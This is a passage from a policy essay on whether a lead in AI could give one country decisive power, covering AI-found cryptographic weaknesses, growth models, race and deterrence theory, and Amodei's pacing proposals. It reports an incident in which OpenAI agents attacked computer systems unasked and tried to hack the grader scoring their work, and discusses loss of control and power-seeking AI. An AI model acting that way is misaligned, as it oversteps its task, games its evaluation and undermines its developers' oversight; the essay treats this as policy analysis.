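Better technology can change the rules of war as well as the choice of moves, which the comparison with rock-paper-scissors leaves out. An army with weapons that its enemy can't see or reach doesn't need to guess the enemy's next move correctly. Weisiger accepts that a modern army can crush one that is unprepared for modern war, as happened in Iraq, but expects a smaller advantage over another advanced military. His disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about how far apart the two sides would be. Given a gap of four to eight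 months and weapons that take years to build, the war in Ukraine seems a better guide than the war in Iraq.

A government would also have to know what it wanted to achieve. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a series of steps that can fail at several points. A country has to develop better AI, put it to use, and gain an advantage from it in a particular contest. It also needs a "theory of victory", an account of how that advantage leads to the result it wants despite everything its opponent does. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some cases, but he thinks other bottlenecks and the opponent's countermeasures will limit the number of such cases, and that the lead in AI may be too small or too brief to decide the outcome.

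Lohn's chain shows a gap in the argument for a disarming strike. Even if the strike worked, the attacker would still have to stop a large, hostile country from rearming after attacking it with nuclear weapons.

### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

AI could also produce a strategic advantage without a new weapon. On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government before the announcement. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the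 discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

If only one state knew of such weaknesses, it might be able to read a rival's secrets or impersonate its officials. It would have gained that power without building anything its rival could see, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that AI can produce strategic surprises.

The rest of the story fits his argument less well. If two companies could find such weaknesses separately, a third probably could too. A defence is also available. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies have brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. The Record reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change. But switching can't protect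 messages already intercepted and stored.

Because the companies named no algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether any nuclear command system depends on one of them. The joint statement describes no immediate threat to the public, and the British agency saw none. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Nuclear forces can also protect their most important orders without relying on mathematical problems that are hard to solve. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. In the 1940s, the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that no amount of computing can break an encrypted message if its key is truly random, has the same length as the message, and is never reused.

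Outsiders can't judge from one public announcement how many such discoveries exist. A government that wanted to exploit a weakness would keep it secret, so its rivals would have no reason to hurry their switch to safer codes.

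## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country that produced most of the world's output could outspend its rivals on everything, including weapons, without attacking anyone. The economic half of premise 4 is that a lead in AI could put a country in that position. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that it probably could, but only if the country tried hard to stop others from copying its technology. He calls the essay speculative, and he leaves aside whether other countries would go to war to stop one country from outgrowing them.

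### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change.

Davidson expects this to end once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country can already spend its output on more machines, but it can't buy a larger population, so workers eventually become scarce. If machines could replace workers, output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then keep getting faster. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

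Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so bigger economies grow faster. Suppose one country produces 60 percent of the world's output and starts out growing at 3 percent a year, while the rest of the world produces 40 percent and grows at 2. The country's share rises to 69 percent after 20 years, 86 percent after 30 and 98 percent after 33. Four months later the formula gives an infinite output, so at some point it must stop describing any real economy. Davidson's argument needs it to hold only until output doubles every couple of years or faster.

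He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a White House paper by the president's economists, accepts Robin Hanson's point that AI able to do every human task would make growth explosive, but it analyses only narrower kinds of AI.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose a country with 25 percent of world output, about the American share, grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 3 and rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. A 90 percent share means a ratio of 9 to 1, which is 27 times the starting ratio. The time needed is

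ln 27 / ln 1.26 ≈ 14 years

The country would pass half of world output in less than five years. But if the rest of the world followed the same path three years later, the country's share would reach 40 percent and stay there, because both would then be growing at 30 percent.

If growth keeps accelerating, a three-year delay has a much larger effect, because the leader is always ahead by the amount it grew in the last three years, and that amount keeps increasing. The table gives the share of world output held by a country that began with 25 percent and stays three years ahead of the rest of the world.

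| Time the leader's output takes to double | Its growth over the latest three years | Its share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 years (30 percent a year) | 2.2-fold | 40 percent |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 71 percent |
| 6 months | 64-fold | 95 percent |
| 3 months | 4,096-fold | 99.9 percent |

Growth of 30 percent is an extreme assumption. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND study, compared economies that use autonomous AI agents with economies that use AI only as a tool. The economies with agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster on average. The advantage reached 25 points only where agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce. If the leader grew 6.8 percent a year and everyone else grew 3 percent, the leader would take about 91 years to go from a quarter of world output to 90 percent.

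### Trade with the rest of the world

Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. If the United States had 25 percent of world output and accelerated alone, the other 75 percent could form a larger bloc and outgrow it, provided they had the same technology. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can cut the others off without risking being outgrown. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

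Davidson thinks AI could also take the United States past half of world output by itself. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would go from 25 to 73 percent. The calculation uses the ratio because a 25 percent share can't itself rise eightfold. Britain is weak evidence that this could happen, though, because it started from a very small share and produced only about a tenth of the world's output even at its peak.

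No country can make everything its economy needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on equipment and skills from several countries. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two thirds, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. But the other countries could still trade with each other, so they might lose less. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of it and the others lost only one third of theirs, its share would fall to 43 percent. Davidson replies that the leader could separate from the others gradually, or use the threat of separating to get better terms.

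### Copying the leader's technology

Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a leading country could stop others from copying its technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies that others had already invented. Besides preventing spying and distillation, a leader would have to keep other countries from obtaining its robots and chips, since engineers could take them apart to learn how to copy them.

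The leading country's companies would have strong reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American companies would often earn the most by having their AI tell German workers how to make better robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots, also in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but it would be giving up income now for a larger share of world output later, and Chinese companies might win the customers instead.

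He thinks two kinds of leader might accept that cost. A small group that had seized power in the United States could use obedient AI to block trade that helped other countries catch up. More plausibly, the United States and its allies could extend their controls on chip exports to hold back authoritarian rivals.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying. The commenter argues that once AI systems do all the sensitive research, no people will know the secrets and rivals will have no way to place a human spy among the researchers. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a good reason to expect fewer leaks from the laboratory, but rivals could still copy the robot in the German factory,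 because the leader has to sell or use its inventions somewhere to grow rich from them.

A country might also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy, its rivals could later copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of that energy. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim more than 60 percent of the energy.

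### A model in which leads grow or fade

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, looks for the conditions under which a lead grows instead of fading. In this model of two competing economies, the follower gradually catches up in how good its AI is and how widely it uses it. But the leader's wider use of AI also gives it experience that improves the AI, and better AI finds more uses. If hardware is plentiful and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, the lead grows when

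β × ρ > a × b

Here β measures how strongly use improves AI, ρ measures how strongly better AI increases use, and a and b are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. If both gaps would otherwise close at 20 percent a year, ab is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the lead disappears. With both at 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the lead grows. A country could therefore pull away without an intelligence explosion.

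Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The lead faded in only about 20 percent of them. That figure is weak evidence of how likely a lasting lead is, because it depends heavily on the range chosen for one setting, the effect of the gap in AI quality on its own growth. The range ran from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero makes the lead grow, so five eighths of the simulations were bound to diverge whatever the other settings were. Sytsma says the results are not a forecast.

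The simulations are more useful for comparing causes. AI sped up its own improvement in 96 percent of the simulations in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent such a gap by restricting the leader's computing power and supply chains once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. Both figures hold only if a country with a fifth of its rival's income could impose such measures.

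### How earlier powers took the lead

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rise by spreading a *general-purpose technology* through their economies faster than their rivals do, rather than by inventing it first. A general-purpose technology is one with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity and possibly AI.

One of Ding's cases is the American rise between 1870 and 1914. He told The Wire China that the United States was very far from the frontier of scientific research, and that Britain and Germany were ahead in new chemistry. American companies were better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable-parts manufacturing from one industry to another. The country also trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could adapt the machines to new uses. By 1914 it had overtaken Britain as the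 leading economy, although it had not led in many of the inventions now associated with the period.

If AI follows the same pattern, the country with the best model could gain less than one whose hospitals, factories and offices use a slightly worse model well. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly argues that the United States and China lead in frontier models but won't necessarily benefit most from AI. A country's labour market, public finances and readiness for change also affect how much it benefits.

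Ding's history fits AI that people have to learn to use. It is a less reliable guide to AI that could install itself, retrain the staff and run the factory, because the supply of skilled engineers would no longer limit how fast the technology spread. His cases also concern which country became the largest power, and none of those countries came close to producing 90 percent of the world's output.

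Chinese policy strongly emphasizes spreading the use of AI. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan that Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* calls the country's most comprehensive for AI so far. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, according to the South China Morning Post.

These are only targets. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, doubts that China is better at spreading AI. An essay in the China Leadership Monitor found a large gap between China's ability to invent AI and its ability to put it to use. Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt earlier digital technologies, and the country had too few skilled AI workers.

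### Is there a race to win?

Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Lawfare, 2026) that the competition has no finish line and that economic dominance is an especially unlikely outcome. Users of many digital products stay with the market leader because everyone else uses it, but AI models have few such network effects. Customers can switch to a cheaper or faster model, and the labs keep changing places in the rankings.

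Arbel and Tokson also think that a leader can speed up its rivals by showing them what works. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods are easier to copy.

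Their argument about network effects is mainly about profits. If competition makes AI cheap, the gains go to whoever uses it, which supports Ding's view but doesn't rule out one country using it far better than the rest. Their argument about self-improving AI is less convincing. They expect diminishing returns, and say that unless self-improvement brings exponential gains, competitors will catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves. But if growth accelerates, a rival that starts three years late can follow the same path and still fall further behind in output each year.

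In *2025 letter*, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, also rejects the idea of a race with a clear end. He suggests that the United States and China each need to "win the AI future", by which he means both building good models and spreading them through society. Because Chinese labs are close behind, he doubts that the United States could keep superintelligence to itself for long. He wants the country to build more power plants, revive its manufacturing and help companies and workers use AI. Otherwise, he thinks China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

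### How AGI could add to a country's power or reduce it

A lead in AI becomes power only when a country uses it for something valuable, at a lower cost than the alternatives. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, sets out five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China:

1. It could raise economic growth and productive capacity.
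2. It could give one country more influence over the information that people around the world receive.
3. It could provide new military capabilities.
4. People could lose control of it on a large scale.
5. It could change politics at home and abroad.

The last two could weaken the country that builds AGI first. For example, a government that automated much of its economy within a few years might face so much unrest that it had to slow down, while a rival learned from its mistakes. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society.

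CNAS also describes four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to build it, one has it, and both have it. The argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world depends on the third phase lasting. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first, and China could make the same preparations. The phases may also be hard to tell apart, since AGI might arrive gradually and outsiders might not be able to observe it.

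### Computing, electricity and factories

The United States leads in what AI needs to think, and China leads in much of what it would need to build things.

| Resource | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity, May 2025 | About 75 percent of the world total | About 15 percent |
| Electricity generating capacity, 2024 | Little changed since 2000 | More than 2.5 times the American level, up from a third of it in 2000 |
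| Manufacturing, mid-2020s | About a sixth of world output | Nearly 30 percent |
| Robots | Better software | Better motors, batteries and other parts |

The electricity comparison is from Wang, and the robot comparison is from Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, which warns that China may soon lead in robot software as well. Chinese leaders are investing heavily in robotics. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that Beijing expects true dominance in AI to come from systems that can act on their own in the physical world. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) credits a decade of planning and state funding with giving China an "industrial commons", a shared base that helps its companies develop and make advanced technology.

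These differences matter because an economy can't grow 30 percent a year for long on software alone. In 14 years at that rate, output would rise 39-fold. If each unit of output needed as much electricity as it does now, the United States would have to build about 15 times China's 2024 generating capacity. Even if AI made the economy ten times more energy-efficient, the country would need nearly four times the generating capacity it has today. China took 24 years to go from a third of American capacity to two and a half times as much.

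Growth could be faster if robots built factories that built more robots. Davidson considers a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machines and buildings. If these doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. He estimated that, just after AGI, doubling would take about a year, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He has since become more open to monthly doubling, because AI might improve a great deal through software alone before the building began.

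Suppose the rest of the world's economy were six months behind the American one, which is about the gap between the best Chinese and American models. If output doubled every year, the American share of world output would rise from 25 percent to only about 32 percent. To reach 90 percent, the American economy would have to double every five or six weeks. However, economies can be much further apart than models. A country may get equally good AI within months and still take years to build the robots and power stations to use it fully, and at present China is better placed to build them.

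## Whether trying to be first defeats its own purpose

Racing to build superhuman AI might be a mistake even if the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. The race could start a war, end with an AI that nobody controls, or leave a few people in charge of the winning country. Premise 5 holds only if the first builder controls its AI and is willing to use its advantage. The argument for racing also works only if trying to be first is safer than holding back.

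A builder's unwillingness to use its advantage would do little to reassure its rivals, because intentions are hard to prove. Even if a government never meant to dominate anyone, other governments would have to plan around what it could do.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons people give for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Three dangers follow from these assumptions, and a country would have to overcome all of them to win.

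The earliest danger is war. If an American superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has good reason to stop the project while it still can. It might hack or bomb data centres and chip factories, hoping that a limited attack wouldn't lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

1. China doesn't realise what is at stake. But then the United States has no rival to race against.
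2. The United States hides the project. But China could watch its data centres, electricity use and supply chains.
3. China thinks it can win. But then the race is very close, and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

Spying doesn't solve the problem, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the research, and an attack may be China's only way to avoid falling behind if it can't.

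Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly turned to military conflict. Real governments have more to lose than players. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, even though China had no nuclear weapons yet.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that a government might do so again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's labs.

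A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue it is more likely if superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage. If AI improved slowly, other states could keep up or intervene, so a decisive lead probably requires very fast progress. Control is also hardest when progress is fast, because methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. A race makes this worse by drawing people and chips away from safety work. Losing control would also do more harm, because an AI that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the country that built it.

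Present systems give some reason for concern. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt. The incident shows that developers can't yet rely on their agents to stay within a task, but it doesn't show that a more capable AI would try to seize power. Researchers disagree about whether it would. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 percent of respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

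The last danger is to the winner's own political system. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to protect democracy could end it. An AI that gave the United States an overwhelming advantage over other countries would give whoever ran it a similar advantage over other Americans. The AI would refuse an illegal order only if its designers had given it principles that took priority over its operators' instructions. Deciding on those principles would take time and public debate, which a secret, hurried project would not allow.

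The argument that trying to be first defeats its own purpose is an effective reply to someone who is confident that superintelligence would be decisive. It is weaker if AI can't disarm a nuclear power, because China would then have less reason to attack, although the United States would also have less reason to race.

A supporter of racing can also reply that a Chinese superintelligence would carry the same dangers, and that the United States would have no say in how China handled them. One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples supports this reply. Suppose the American government thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control, building is the safer choice. Not building becomes safer if an agreement with China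 can bring the 20 percent chance below 10 percent.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of attack could produce restraint even without a treaty. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. They reason as follows:

1. If a rival builds superintelligence, it will either control the AI and be able to dominate everyone else, or lose control and endanger everyone. Other states will want to prevent both.
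2. Sabotage is fairly easy. Spies can bribe or blackmail a lab's staff, and hackers can corrupt its training data or shut down the cooling in its data centres. As a last resort, a state can bomb the data centres or threaten something else its rival values.
3. Protection is difficult. A large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.
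4. Each state therefore expects its bid for dominance to fail and doesn't make one.

They believe this already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but they suggest several ways to make it safer. Governments should tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses, develop better cyberweapons so that they have less need for missiles, and build data centres away from cities. Inspections would help states to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. An AI might do the inspecting and report only whether a site was following the rules.

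Knowing when to carry out the threat is much harder than in nuclear deterrence. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but outsiders can't see exactly when a lab's AI starts to improve itself. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still produced only a rough estimate of the company's pace. A foreign intelligence agency with less access could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Sabotage may also achieve too little. A lab that keeps copies of its model in several places can start again. A few months' delay could still help a rival that was only four to eight months behind, but the rival might have to attack repeatedly, and each attack would help the lab improve its defences.

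Secrecy is also in tension with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favour cyberattacks partly because training often goes wrong anyway, so the victim may not realise that anyone has attacked. That would slow the project, but it wouldn't deter a government that thought it had been unlucky. A public threat would be a better deterrent, but it would also give the target time to prepare.

So far, the fear of sabotage doesn't seem to have restrained the labs, which openly use AI to speed up their research. Perhaps rival governments don't yet see this as a bid for dominance, or don't think sabotage is worth the risk. Deterrence might begin to work once the danger is more obvious, but by then a fast-moving project could be nearly finished.

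### When racing stops being rational

People often describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to race.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two.) If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why they say that a treaty could work without perfect verification. But the result depends on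 the payoff for mutual restraint. If that were only 3 instead of 10, each state would have to be at least 50 percent confident that the other would hold back.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive the payoffs from assumptions about the race itself. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A pause is temporary and makes development safe, and one of the two states still builds superintelligence in the end. The model has five variables:

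- *C* is the cost of losing control, which both states suffer. Winning safely is worth 1.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner keeps control of its AI, the loser gets 1 − *W*, which is nothing when *W* is 1.
- *s* is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.
- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
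- σ is uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a difference in capability or speed affects who wins.

State *i*, facing state *j*, can expect a payoff of

P(win) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(lose) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

Take two equally capable states, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 percent. The formula then gives these payoffs for different costs of losing control:

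| Choices | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The state races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| The state pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Once *C* passes 1.59, it should pause if its rival does and race if its rival races. Once *C* passes 8.86, it should pause even if its rival races. If the winner's advantage is smaller, with *W* at 0.7, these thresholds fall to 0.81 and 5.91.

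The model also shows how much a state needs to trust its rival. At a *C* of 3, the state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 48 percent chance that its rival will pause too. At a *C* of 5, a 20 percent chance is enough.

These numbers depend on how a government compares two disasters. With *W* at 1, falling behind a rival scores zero, so *C* measures how much worse it would be to lose control of AI. A government that thought the two were equally bad would have a *C* of zero and would always race. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this attitude and compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A government that saw human extinction as many times worse than defeat would pause. The two sides may also disagree about the risk, and one that thinks racing is almost safe may race even though the other would gladly stop.

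Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance. Fifteen percent is 50,000 times the three-in-a-million risk that the physicist Arthur Compton set as acceptable before the first atomic test, when some scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

The model probably makes pausing look too favourable by assuming that a pause removes all the risk. If 5 percent remained, and the speed gained by racing shrank in proportion, the lower threshold would rise from 1.59 to about 2. The model also ends when one state builds superintelligence, although the loser might later build its own, perhaps less carefully. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain.

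They interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such doubt favours pausing. But somebody always wins in their formula, so σ measures how little a state gains by cutting corners. If σ doubles to 0.2, a state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50 percent to only 68 percent, and the thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.16. A government would therefore have less reason to race if safety work slowed its labs down only slightly.

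### The case for racing

A rival may race whatever the United States does. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that are meant to trigger it. Companies want them too. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that pausing alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. The model built by Roussel and colleagues supports part of this argument. In it, a state whose rival is certain to race should usually race too, unless it thinks losing control of AI would be many times worse than losing the race.

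Katzke and Futerman propose a mutual pause, which would need a way to check that both sides are complying. They cite research by Coe and Vaynman, which argues that arms control is rare because an inspection that reveals enough to prove a country is complying may also reveal enough to endanger it. This problem is worst for technology that, like AI, is used everywhere and has both civilian and military uses. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to check, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see and would be separate from the ordinary economy.

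That separation looks less likely in 2026. The companies that sell ordinary AI services are also automating AI research, and satellite images can't show whether chips are being used to serve customers or to improve the next model. Inspectors would have to go inside the data centers, which raises Coe and Vaynman's problem again. Anthropic let METR study its research but redacted most of the best evidence from the published report. An American lab would be far more reluctant to admit inspectors working for China.

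The best argument for staying ahead is that a lead gives time for safety work. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the United States and China were neck and neck, nothing would restrain either side. The model of Roussel and colleagues supports this, but it also shows that a lead can make the leader more careful but not its rival. A state far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice should pause once *C* reaches 1.35, even if its rival keeps racing. Without a lead, it should do so only at 8.86. The state that is behind has little to lose, so it keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.56, even if the leader has paused.

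The leader also has to use its lead for safety work instead of trying to extend it. That is difficult when several American labs are similarly advanced, because if one slows down, another may overtake it long before China catches up. No single company can decide how to use the country's lead over China.

### Amodei's path from superiority to pacing

Amodei has tried to combine a lead with restraint, and his emphasis has changed as AI has improved. In 2024, he hoped that democracies' "robust military superiority" might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's dominance at the end of the Cold War. Katzke and Futerman quote these phrases as examples of what might convince China that an American project threatens its survival.

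For the next year and a half, Amodei and Anthropic focused on keeping China behind. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor the United States could control. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", but he also named AI companies as the next tier of risk, according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). In a paper published in May, Anthropic urged the United States not to squander its advantage by making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In June, Amodei proposed that democracies share their supply chains and deny adversaries access to them, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports.

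In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei also called for the democracies to slow down too. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the incident with OpenAI's agents had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

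Amodei's plan has three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law prevents competitors from cooperating. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei still wanted Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. In his view, the United States can safely slow down if it holds China back at the same time.

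Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

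Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because a lab could keep using its previous model for research while it waited.

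These delays also have to fit within the American lead. If Chinese labs kept up their pace, a 12-week delay would use up between a third and two thirds of a lead of four to eight months, and a year would use up all of it. The lead might shrink by less, since Chinese labs learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. Still, American labs could accept the longer delays and stay ahead only if chip controls widen the gap or China slows down too.

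Other critics doubt that Anthropic is the right company to lead a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the industry should not regulate itself, and points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's competitors, responded favourably to the proposal.

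Supporters of racing also criticized the call to slow down. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with President Trump, who had responded to the call by insisting that whoever wins AI wins.

A third group accepts the need for caution but thinks Amodei's hostility to China undermines it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that a government can oppress its own people without threatening other countries. It says Amodei overlooks the *security dilemma*, in which one country's steps to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe,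 so they arm too. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger".

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* would start with verifying frontier AI, the step that Amodei leaves until last. It proposes a United Nations process with a major role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. This would give countries outside the two rival camps a say, though the United States and China would still have to let inspectors into their labs.

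### What Washington and Beijing say

American leaders talk about AI as a race that one country will win. Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and added that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues also quote his administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to victory. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks share this view.

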